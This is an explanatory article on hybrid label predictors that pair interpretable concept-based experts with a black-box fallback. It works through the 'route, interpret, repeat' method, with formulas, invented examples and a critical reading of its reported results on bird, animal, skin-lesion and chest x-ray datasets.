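# Hybrid label predictors: interpretable experts for most examples, a black box for the rest

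## What is a hybrid label predictor, and why leave some examples unexplained?

A hybrid label predictor is a classifier with two parts. An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, labels the inputs it can handle well. A black box, usually a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, labels the rest, and a person cannot follow its reasoning by reading it. People can read the reason for a label only if it came from the interpretable model. Designers leave the other labels unexplained because an interpretable model that has to cover every input often makes more mistakes than the black box would.

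### Concepts first, then the label

A label predictor is the second stage of a concept bottleneck model, a name that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave to an older idea. A concept is a property that a person can name and check in an input, such as grey legs in a photograph of a bird. The first stage, *g*, takes the photograph *x* and returns a score for each concept on a fixed list. The label predictor, *f*, takes those scores and returns the species. The whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the photograph can influence the label only through the concept scores.

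Given a photograph of a bay-breasted warbler, the first stage might return high scores for "grey legs" and "solid belly" and a low score for "hooked bill". The label predictor combines these into a score for each species. A birdwatcher who sees that the legs are black can overwrite the "grey legs" score and see whether the predicted species changes. Koh and colleagues built such a model for CUB, a benchmark of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. Their first stage was a large image network, and their label predictor was a single layer of weights. Only the second stage is readable, because the model doesn't show how the image network arrives at a the score for a concept such as "grey legs".

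### Why one simple label predictor can lose accuracy

In Koh and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary image network without concepts misclassified 17.5% of the test birds. When they trained the concept stage first and the label predictor afterwards, the error rose to 24.3%. Training both stages together brought it down to 19.9%, but let the label influence what the concept scores came to mean. On knee x-rays, where the ten concepts were ones that radiologists use directly to grade arthritis, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

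The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from a stronger bird classifier with 88% accuracy, and a concept bottleneck model of the same kind reached 65%. A more flexible label predictor, which produces logical formulas over the concepts, raised this only to 71%.

One cause is that the concepts may be incomplete, lacking properties that separate one label from another. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training classifiers without the photographs, using only the concepts that a human annotator had marked for each one. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy for widely used concept models is 70% or more. Some of the shortfall is noise, because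 a single crowd worker annotated each picture, and Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as a reference point and not a ceiling.

Other researchers treat the same 112 concepts as complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, cuts the list to 22 to get an incomplete version for testing. The disagreement arises mostly because people have different annotations in mind. Koh and colleagues replaced the annotations of individual pictures with a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are marked as having black wings, all crows are. After the vote, each species has its own fixed pattern of concepts, and a lookup table from pattern to species never errs. The concepts a person can check in a single photograph narrow down the species far less.

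A network can compensate for missing concepts by encoding extra information about the label in the concept scores, which researchers call leakage. In the experiments of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models with an incomplete set of concepts kept their accuracy as long as training put little weight on getting the concepts right. When that weight was high, label accuracy fell, which suggests that the earlier accuracy had depended on leakage.

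Variation within a class causes trouble even when the list of concepts is good. Males and females of one species can differ in plumage, and photographs can show different parts of the bird, so a single formula has to average over these differences. For the bay-breasted warbler, Ghosh and colleagues found that a single label predictor used the same formula, with the same concepts, for every photograph. When they trained several interpretable models on different parts of the data, one used the solid belly, another the multicoloured back and a third the grey legs. This example covers only one species and does not establish how much of the accuracy gap comes from such variation.

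Mistakes from the first stage also add up under strict rules. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a model that checks Sudoku boards. A valid board must satisfy 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If the model misjudges each concept independently with probability ε, it rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>27</sup>. With an error rate of 1% per concept, it rejects about 24% of valid boards.

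### The hybrid, written as a formula

A hybrid drops the requirement that one readable model fit everything. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define it as a triple ⟨*h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>s</sub>, Ω⟩. Here *h*<sub>c</sub> is the complex model (the black box), *h*<sub>s</sub> is the simple, interpretable model, and Ω is the region of inputs that the gate sends to the simple model. The prediction for an input *x* is

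$$
\langle h_c, h_s, \Omega\rangle(x) =
\begin{cases}
h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega,\\
h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a four-line hybrid of this form that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The prediction is "no" for someone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, "yes" for someone aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, and "no" for someone aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, handles everybody else. The rules both give predictions and define the region Ω, which is made up of the people they describe.

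In the concept version, the gate and the interpretable model take the concepts as input, while the black box takes the image network's internal representation of the photograph. The black box can therefore use information that is missing from the concept list.

Coverage is the probability that an input falls in the region, C<sub>Ω</sub> = P(*x* ∈ Ω). In practice, it is the share of a dataset that the interpretable model handles. Ferry and colleagues call it transparency. A pure black box has coverage 0 and a fully interpretable model has coverage 1.

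The cost of coverage follows from the formula. Outside Ω the hybrid and the black box return identical labels, so any difference in accuracy arises inside it. Write *a*<sub>s</sub> and *a*<sub>c</sub> for the accuracy of the simple model and the black box on inputs inside Ω. Then

$$
\text{accuracy(hybrid)} - \text{accuracy(black box)} = C_\Omega\,(a_s - a_c).
$$

The simple model may be far less accurate than the black box over the data as a whole, but the hybrid loses no accuracy as long as the simple model is as accurate as the black box in the region it handles.

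### Ten photographs, two rules and a fallback

Suppose the task is to tell bay-breasted warblers from other birds in ten invented photographs. Rule 1 labels a bird "warbler" if it has grey legs and a solid belly. Rule 2 labels any remaining bird "other" if it has a hooked bill. The black box labels the rest.

| Photograph | Rule that applies | True label | Rule's label | Black box's label | Hybrid's label |
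|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Rule 1 | warbler | warbler | warbler | warbler |
| 2 | Rule 1 | warbler | warbler | other (wrong) | warbler |
| 5, 6 | Rule 2 | other | other | other | other |
| 7 | Rule 2 | warbler | other (wrong) | warbler | other (wrong) |
| 8, 9 | none | warbler | none | warbler | warbler |
| 10 | none | other | none | warbler (wrong) | warbler (wrong) |

The rules apply to seven of the ten photographs, so coverage is 70%. They label six of those seven correctly, and the black box labels two of the other three correctly, so the hybrid gets eight right. The black box alone also gets eight right. It labels six of the seven covered photographs correctly, as the rules do, but gets a different bird wrong. The hybrid therefore makes seven of the ten decisions readable without lowering overall accuracy.

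Choosing a different region gives different results. Using the rules without a black box requires a default label, such as "other", for the last three photographs.

| Model | Coverage | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 0% | 8 |
| Rule 1, then black box | 40% | 9 |
| Rules 1 and 2, then black box | 70% | 8 |
| Rules 1 and 2, then "other" | 100% | 7 |

With rule 1 alone, the hybrid beats the black box because the rule corrects the mistake on photograph 2. The formula gives the same gain, 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1, or one photograph in ten. Raising coverage from 70% to 100% means the hybrid labels one fewer photograph correctly, which is the reason to leave some examples unexplained.

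### From rule sets to concepts

The idea came from work on tables and text that did not use concepts. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019), first circulated in 2018, proposed replacing a black box only on the part of the data where it is "overkill". Wang compares this to a hospital where a nurse or resident can diagnose patients with textbook symptoms and senior doctors are called in for the irregular cases. In Wang's heart-disease example, three rules come before the black box. One predicts no disease for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of a particular type.

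Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, turned this into a general framework that allowed sparse linear models as well as rules. They plotted accuracy against coverage, from the pure black box to the pure interpretable model. Training needed only the black box's predictions, so the owner of a confidential system could take part without revealing its inner workings. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues extended the approach to images and concepts with "route, interpret, repeat", which extracts a series of interpretable models from one trained network.

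Two older families of models use nearly the same two-case formula, but aim to reduce errors. A classifier with a reject option returns no prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace this idea back to 1970. In learning to defer, a person's judgement is the second case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier with a rejector so that the classifier and the person together make as few errors as possible. The best policy hands a case over when the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. A hybrid aims for readable decisions, so it uses the rules when they are as good as the black box, and sometimes when they are a little worse.

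### Two objections to mixing

Some researchers think a black box should not be used at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use for bail and parole, draws on more than 130 factors but predicts rearrest no better than three rules about age and past crimes.

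Rudin also objects to explaining a black box after the fact with a second, simpler model. If the explanation always matched the black box, one could use it instead of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody can be sure which ones. A hybrid with 90% coverage is better because the rule for a covered input actually computes the label from the features, and the gate marks the inputs that have no explanation. Rudin's objection still applies in full to those marked inputs.

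The opposite view is that one should use the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, urged statisticians to adopt complex algorithmic models for their accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, concede that such explanations only approximate the black box but argue that they are still useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest x-rays with the help of an AI system. Radiologists who also saw which parts of the image had influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its output. The highlighting made them more likely to follow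 the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. One can combine this approach with a hybrid by running an explainer on the inputs that go to the black box, as Wang and Lin note.

Whether a fallback is worth having depends on the task. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems, where the same input can lead to different outcomes, from problems where the input settles the label. Predicting rearrest is a noisy problem, so many different models tie for the best accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language. Bird photographs also settle their labels, but the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes varies across image datasets. On a set of animal photographs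 with 85 concepts, Ghosh and colleagues measured 88% for a plain concept bottleneck model and 89% for the black box, so a fallback could add almost nothing. On the bird photographs, the gap was 23 points.

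## How does "route, interpret, repeat" build its experts and its residual network?

"Route, interpret, repeat" starts from a trained image classifier and replaces it piece by piece. Each round trains an expert, an interpretable model for part of the data, and a gate that selects the inputs the expert handles. The round then retrains the classifier's last layers on the remaining inputs, and the next round starts from the retrained network. The network left after the last round is the residual network, which labels the inputs that no expert handles. *Route, Interpret, Repeat* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the procedure to photographs of birds and animals, skin lesions and chest x-rays.

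### Splitting the black box and reading concepts from it

Call the original black box *B*<sub>0</sub>. Ghosh and colleagues cut it into two parts. The embedding Φ turns an image *x* into a long list of numbers, and the head *H*<sub>0</sub> turns those numbers into a score for each class:

$$
B_0(x) = H_0(\Phi(x)).
$$

In ResNet-101, one of the paper's image networks, the embedding includes everything up to the fourth block of layers. The embedding stays frozen from this point on. Later rounds change only the head, which keeps the amount of computation low.

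A separate function, *t*, predicts an image's concept scores, *c* = *t*(Φ(*x*)), from its embedding. This is simplest when the dataset has concept labels. For the CUB birds, Ghosh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy annotations and trained *t* on 108 concepts. Their skin-lesion images had no concept labels, so they took nine concepts, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, from a different dermatology dataset that had them.

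For chest x-rays, the concepts come from radiologists' written reports. *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023), a follow-up on x-rays alone, used 107 anatomical terms and observations that a language-processing program had extracted from the reports. In the instructions published with the x-ray code, Ghosh and colleagues tell users to delete the disease being predicted from this list by hand. Otherwise "pneumonia" would be one of the concepts for predicting pneumonia, and an expert could copy it.

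The experts use only the concepts that *t* predicts with an accuracy or AUROC above 0.7 on validation images. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The cut-off is lenient, because at an AUROC of 0.7 *t* ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round. The accuracy test is even easier to pass for rare concepts. If one bird in ten has a hooked bill, a function that always answers "no" is 90% accurate.

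### The gate

The gate for round *k*, written π<sub>*k*</sub>, is a neural network that takes the concept scores and returns a number between 0 and 1. At prediction time, expert *k* labels the image if the number is at least 0.5. Otherwise the image goes to the next gate, or to the residual network if there are no gates left.

Because the embedding and *t* are frozen, an image has the same concept scores in every round. The gates use no other information about the image, so two images with identical scores always take the same route, even if they differ in ways the concept list leaves out.

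Training treats the gate's output as a probability, because a hard cut at 0.5 would give the optimiser no gradient to follow. An image reaches expert *k* if every earlier gate passes it on and gate *k* accepts it. The probability of this is

$$
p_k(c) = \pi_k(c)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1-\pi_i(c)\bigr).
$$

The earlier gates no longer change by the time round *k* begins, so only the factor π<sub>*k*</sub>(*c*) is still trainable.

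### One photograph through three rounds

Take a photograph of a bay-breasted warbler for which the three gates return the invented values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Round | Gate value | Probability of arriving | Weight in training the expert | Weight in retraining the head | Route at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | passes on |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | passes on |
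| 3 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.336 | 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084 | expert 3 labels it |

In round 1, expert 1 trains to imitate the original black box, with this photograph weighted 0.3. The head then retrains with the photograph weighted 0.7, which produces a new black box for expert 2 to imitate. Rounds 2 and 3 repeat these steps. The three expert weights and the final 0.084 add up to 1.

The photograph influences the training of all three experts by similar amounts, although only expert 3 will label it. Soft training weights and hard routing can differ even more. If the third gate had returned 0.45, the photograph would have gone to the residual network, even though its probability of going to some expert would have been 77% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.55).

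### The expert is a small logic network

Each expert is a shallow neural network. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) designed this type of network in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* so that people could extract logical rules from it. Each expert has ten hidden neurons in most of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. Its first layer has a separate copy for each class and pushes the network to rely on few concepts.

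The layer starts by measuring how strongly each concept connects to the rest of the network. For concept *j* this is γ<sub>*j*</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of the weights that leave it. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, makes the concepts compete:

$$
\beta_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/T_c}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/T_c}}, \qquad \tilde\beta_j = \frac{\beta_j}{\max_l \beta_l}.
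$$

The network then multiplies each concept score by its attention weight β̃<sub>*j*</sub>. The concept with the largest weight always has a weight of 1, and a concept with a weight near 0 has almost no effect.

The lower the temperature *T*<sub>c</sub>, the more it shrinks the attention weights of concepts with weaker connections. Suppose grey legs, a solid belly and a hooked bill have connection strengths of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0. With a temperature of 0.7, which Ghosh and colleagues use for experts drawn from ResNet-101, their attention weights are 1, 0.75 and 0.06. With a temperature of 6.0, which they use for experts drawn from a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network), the weights are 1, 0.97 and 0.72.

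A penalty on the entropy of the shares also favours short explanations:

$$
\mathcal{H}(\beta) = -\sum_j \beta_j \log \beta_j.
$$

The entropy is zero when one concept has all the weight and largest when all concepts have equal weight. Barbiero and colleagues also tried the more common penalty on the sum of the connection strengths, but found it did too little to suppress concepts unrelated to the class.

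The attention weights depend on the network's parameters and not on the image, so for a given class, an expert ranks the concepts in the same order for every image. This is why the single label predictor used the same concepts for every bay-breasted warbler, while several experts could use different concepts for different images of the species.

### Copying the black box

Expert *k* trains mainly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the class scores of a large one. The scores contain more information than the label. They show, for example, which other species the black box considered likely. The loss for one image, with true label *y*, is

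$$
\ell_{\text{distil}} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\tfrac{B_{k-1}(x)}{T}\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\tfrac{E_k(c)}{T}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(E_k(c),\,y\bigr).
$$

Here *E*<sub>*k*</sub> is the expert and *B*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the black box left over from the previous round. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the expert's class probabilities are from the black box's. CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the expert for giving the true label a low probability.

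The temperature *T* flattens the probabilities so that the less likely classes matter more. If the black box gives two species scores of 6 and 2, the ordinary probabilities are 98% and 2%. Ghosh and colleagues set *T* to 10 for the birds, which divides the scores by 10 and makes the probabilities 60% and 40%. The flattening also shrinks the gradients, and the factor *T*<sup>2</sup> compensates.

α is 0.9 for birds with ResNet-101 and 0.99 for the vision transformer. The expert is therefore trained mainly to match the black box's predictions, including its mistakes, and the true label has a small weight. The full loss ℓ adds the entropy penalty, multiplied by 0.0001.

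### Choosing the inputs while learning to label them

The images that the expert specialises in are not fixed in advance, so the gate has to find a subset that the expert can handle while the expert gets better on that subset. Ghosh and colleagues train the two together with a method that Geifman and El-Yaniv developed in *SelectiveNet* (2019) for classifiers with a reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare the task to an exam on ten topics in which students choose five questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study all ten.

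The training minimises the selective risk, which is roughly the expert's average loss on the images it takes:

$$
R_k = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_k(c_j)\,\ell\bigl(B_{k-1}(x_j),E_k(c_j)\bigr)}{\zeta_k}, \qquad \zeta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_k(c_j).
$$

The sums run over all *m* training images, and ζ<sub>*k*</sub> is the coverage of round *k*, measured as the average gate value. Dividing by coverage prevents the gate from making the loss zero by accepting nothing.

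The gate could still lower the average by accepting only the easiest images. Suppose that in round 1 the gate outputs 1 (accept) for two of ten images and 0 (reject) for the rest, and that the expert's losses on the two accepted images are 0.1 and 0.3. The selective risk is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. If the gate accepted only the easier image, the risk would be 0.1.

A coverage target τ<sub>*k*</sub> removes this incentive. The method requires ζ<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ τ<sub>*k*</sub> and enforces it with a squared penalty for any shortfall:

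$$
L_{\text{sel}} = R_k + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau_k-\zeta_k)^2.
$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, and Ghosh and colleagues use the same value for birds and animals. With a target of 0.2, accepting only one of the ten photographs now gives a loss of 0.1 + 32 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.42, against 0.2 for accepting both. A shortfall of one percentage point adds a penalty of only 0.0032, so the gate can end up slightly below the target. Coverage above the target adds no penalty. Ghosh and colleagues needed larger values of λ for the x-rays, up to 1,024 for the first expert on enlarged hearts.

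A single overall target works badly when one class is rare. On chest x-rays, Ghosh and colleagues found that the early experts tended to take all the images that showed the disease and ignored its subtypes. They therefore set a separate target for each class, equal to the overall target times the class's share of the data. If 3% of patients have the disease and the overall target is 50%, the expert has to take at least 1.5% of the diseased images and 48.5% of the healthy ones. These targets are minimums, so an expert can still take every diseased image. The x-ray version also averages the loss within each class before adding the averages together, which prevents the healthy majority from dominating training.

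### Keeping the expert from specialising too early

At the start of training, the expert has learned nothing, so its losses are a poor guide to which images suit it. If the gate settled on a fifth of the data at this stage, the expert would train only on that fifth and get better at it, which would reinforce the gate's choice. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that a network trained this way overfits to the wrong subset.

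They prevent this with an auxiliary loss that ignores the gate. In Ghosh and colleagues' version it is the average distillation loss over all the training images, plus the entropy penalty:

$$
L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell_{\text{distil}}\bigl(B_{k-1}(x_j),E_k(c_j)\bigr) + \lambda_e\sum_{\text{classes}}\mathcal{H}(\beta), \qquad L = \tfrac12 L_{\text{sel}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{aux}}.
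$$

Half of the training signal therefore comes from the whole dataset throughout the round. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose equal weights without tuning them, and Ghosh and colleagues kept the same weights.

### Extracting a rule for one photograph

A trained expert is still a neural network, so its explanations have to be extracted. Barbiero and colleagues' original method marks each concept "present" if its score is at least 0.5 and "absent" otherwise, and discards concepts with attention below 0.5. It then lists the remaining concepts for many images, with the network's answer for each image, in a truth table. Each row where the answer is "yes" becomes a rule that joins the concepts with AND and puts NOT before the absent ones.

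Ghosh and colleagues choose the concepts separately for each image. They sort them by attention, keep the top 1% and mask the rest. If the expert's label differs from the one it gives with all the concepts, they unmask more, in order of attention, until the original label returns. An invented example with the expert for warblers looks like this:

| Concepts left unmasked | Expert's label |
|---|---|
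| all 108 | warbler |
| grey legs (present) | other |
| grey legs (present), hooked bill (absent) | other |
| grey legs (present), hooked bill (absent), solid belly (present) | warbler |

The search stops there, and the rule for this photograph is

$$
\text{grey legs} \wedge \neg\,\text{hooked bill} \wedge \text{solid belly} \rightarrow \text{warbler}.
$$

Masking one more concept, the solid belly, would change the label. Unmasking the hooked bill did not change the label, so it is in the rule only because it ranks above the solid belly. The search also stops at the first match, without checking whether unmasking more concepts would change the label again.

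A rule can rely entirely on the absence of a feature. For example, one skin-lesion expert labelled a group of images benign because they had no blue-whitish veil.

Joining the rules for a class's images with OR gives a rule for the whole class. Barbiero and colleagues add the rules in order of how many images each fits, and stop when another rule no longer improves validation accuracy. Standard logic software can then shorten the result, for example from "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

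### Refitting the head and deciding when to stop

Once expert *k* has finished training, the method computes what Ghosh and colleagues call the residual, which is the black box's output minus the expert's:

$$
r_k(x,c) = B_{k-1}(x) - E_k(c).
$$

It then trains a new head *H*<sub>*k*</sub> on the frozen embedding so that *B*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) = *H*<sub>*k*</sub>(Φ(*x*)) matches the residual. Each image's loss has a weight equal to the probability that no expert has taken it so far:

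$$
\ell\bigl(r_k(x,c),\,B_k(x)\bigr)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-\pi_i(c)\bigr).
$$

Images that an earlier gate accepted with a value near 1 have almost no influence on the new head. *B*<sub>*k*</sub> then becomes the black box for round *k* + 1, which has a new gate and a new expert.

The rounds end when the experts together cover at least 90% of the data or when the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. For the medical images, AUROC replaces accuracy. An earlier version of the paper set the coverage limit at 85%. The accuracy limit is sensible because the next expert would otherwise learn to imitate a network that is wrong on more than 30% of images. Ghosh and colleagues trained six experts for the birds. For the x-rays, the follow-up used four or five per disease.

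### Can a difference of outputs work as a classifier?

The definition of the residual is hard to reconcile with its use. In the x-ray paper, the subtraction applies to logits, the raw class scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Yet the new head, which is trained to match this difference, has to classify every image that reaches it.

To see the problem, suppose the black box scores a photograph 4 for "warbler" and 1 for "other", and expert 1 passes it on.

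| Expert's scores (warbler, other) | Difference (warbler, other) | Label from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 3, 0.5 | warbler |
| 4, 1 | 0, 0 | none |
| 5, 0 | −1, 1 | other |

In all three cases, both the black box and the expert favour "warbler". The difference gives the same label only if the expert is less sure than the black box. If the expert matches the black box exactly, the difference is zero and gives no label. If the expert is surer, the label flips.

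Nothing in the training ensures that the expert's scores are small on images it does not take. As Ghosh and colleagues write it, the auxiliary loss trains the expert to copy the black box on every image, which drives the difference between the two towards zero. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's design, the auxiliary loss applies to a separate output that the finished model discards. If Ghosh and colleagues did the same, the expert's scores on the images it passes on would be largely unconstrained.

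The subtraction also accumulates over the rounds. If every new head matched its target exactly, the last one would return

$$
B_K(x) = B_0(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k(c).
$$

When no expert takes an image, the last head alone determines its label. The method does not add the experts' scores back, although doing so would recover the original black box. Ghosh and colleagues say the residuals are not there to fix the experts' mistakes.

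In practice the last head classifies well. On the bird photographs left to it by the experts drawn from ResNet-101, it was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the original black box on the same photographs. It is hard to see how a pure difference of scores among 200 species could be that accurate if the experts were good copies. The training loss may partly explain this. Ghosh and colleagues use the same symbol ℓ for the head's loss and the expert's loss, and the expert's loss includes a term for the true label. If the head's loss includes it too, that term would pull the head towards the right class whatever the difference looked like.

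In the published instructions for the x-ray code, the user loads the current expert when training the residual network. This is consistent with a subtraction, but the instructions do not specify the loss. The safest description of the residual network is therefore the original embedding with a head that Ghosh and colleagues retrained, using some mixture of targets, on the images the experts left. Someone building the method from scratch could avoid the difficulty by training each new head to match *B*<sub>*k*−1</sub> directly, with the same weights.

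### How do targets of 20% produce coverage of 90%?

On the bird images, each of the six experts has a coverage target of 0.2, and together they cover about 90% of the images. The targets do not explain that figure. If each expert covered a new 20% of the whole dataset, five would cover everything and the sixth would have no images. If each covered 20% of the images still left, six would cover 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 74%. The targets for other datasets don't match their total coverage either.

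| Images (original network) | Coverage targets | Total if each is a share of all images | Total if each is a share of the images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (both networks) | 0.2 six times | 120% | 74% |
| Animals (ResNet-101) | 0.4, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | 135% | 81% |
| Skin lesions | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 120% | 75% |

The printed formula matches neither interpretation. It averages the gate's values over all the training images, including those that earlier experts have already taken. The gate in round 2 could therefore meet its coverage target by accepting the same images as the gate in round 1. If the first gate accepted those images with a value of 1, they would have zero weight in the numerator of the second expert's selective risk but would still count towards its coverage. The second expert would then have a selective risk of zero and explain nothing new. Total coverage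 did rise from round to round in the experiments, so either the training did not find this solution or the code measures coverage differently.

The average gate value also only loosely indicates how many images an expert will label. With an average of 0.2, the share of images that reach the 0.5 threshold can range from 0%, if every image gets 0.2, to 40%, if four images in ten get 0.5 and the rest get 0.

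Since nothing penalises coverage above the target, the experts may have taken more than 20%. To reach 90% in six rounds, each would need to take about 32% of the remaining images. Geifman and El-Yaniv saw coverage both above and below the target when they trained single classifiers on a set of small photographs. A target of 70% gave 77.3% on the test images, and a target of 95% gave 91.0%. They did not test targets as low as 20%.

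The 90% figure comes from the stopping rule, because Ghosh and colleagues keep adding experts until total coverage is high enough. Users cannot get a particular coverage just by setting the targets. Geifman and El-Yaniv address this after training by replacing the threshold of 0.5 with whatever value gives the desired coverage on a set of unlabelled validation images. With 1,000 such images, their bound puts the true coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention using this method. In "route, interpret, repeat", it would require setting each gate's threshold on the images that reach it, before training the next expert.

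## What did the experiments with route, interpret, repeat find?

In seven tests on photographs and medical images, Ghosh and colleagues got interpretable experts to label at least 90% of the images. The complete hybrid, which combines the experts with a residual network, scored two to five points below the original black box. The hybrid beat a single logic network trained on all the images in five of the seven tests. A rival method that adds a black-box correction to every prediction scored slightly higher than the hybrid in six tests.

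### Seven tests on five datasets

| Images | Task | Original black box | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | name one of 200 species | ResNet-101 | 6 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | name one of 200 species | vision transformer | 6 |
| Animals (AwA2) | name one of 50 kinds | ResNet-101 | 4 |
| Animals (AwA2) | name one of 50 kinds | vision transformer | 6 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | benign or malignant | Inception | 6 |
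| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | benign or malignant | Inception | 6 |
| Chest x-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | fluid around the lungs (effusion) | DenseNet-121 | 3 |

The animal set has 37,322 photographs, and the x-ray set has 220,763 frontal images. SIIM-ISIC tests transfer, because the black box was trained on HAM10000 and then classified lesions from a different collection.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the method with two families of concept models. The first, which includes the ordinary concept bottleneck model, learns its own concepts from training images with concept labels, so the skin lesion experiments do not include it. The second family, post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBMs), extracts concepts from a trained black box, as "route, interpret, repeat" does, but fits one interpretable label predictor to all the images. A variant, PCBM-h, adds an opaque correction to the scores of every image.

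Ghosh and colleagues also built a PCBM whose label predictor is the same small logic network as their experts. It is the most informative baseline because it differs from their method mainly in using one network to label every example.

### The scores, and why the experts' column misleads

The figures for birds and animals are accuracies. Those for medical images are AUROCs.

| Images (original network) | Black box | Concept bottleneck model | PCBM with one logic network | PCBM-h | Experts only | Coverage | Experts plus residual network |
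|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet-101) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds (transformer) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals (ResNet-101) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Animals (transformer) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | none | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
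| Skin lesions (SIIM-ISIC) | 0.85 | none | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
| Chest x-rays | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude from the "experts only" column that their method does not hurt the black box's performance. But that column appears to count only the images that the experts took, while every other model had to label every image. If the column counted the remaining images as errors, adding the residual network to label them could not lower the score. Yet the score fell in all four accuracy tests.

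The experts therefore have an easier set of images than their competitors, but the table doesn't show how much easier. With ResNet-101, the single logic network labelled 80% of all the bird photographs correctly. If the experts left out a tenth of the photographs, the single network's accuracy on the rest could be anywhere from 78% to 89%, depending on how it did on the omitted tenth. That range includes the experts' 86%. A direct comparison would require scoring the single network on exactly the photographs that the experts handled.

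The last column covers every image, so it is the fair one to compare with the baselines. In that column, the hybrid beats the single logic network in five of the seven tests. Its lead is largest on the transferred skin lesions (0.82 against 0.73) and the x-rays (0.86 against 0.81). Ghosh and colleagues also tried four other concept models on the ResNet-101 birds, and the best reached 0.81, which is 0.03 below the hybrid.

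In the other two tests, the single logic network beats the hybrid, and on the animals with ResNet-101, the plain concept bottleneck model beats the hybrid by two points. A designer who wants readable labels has no reason to accept a fallback in these three tests, because one interpretable label predictor covers every image and scores higher. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the strong results on animals to that dataset's rich concept annotations.

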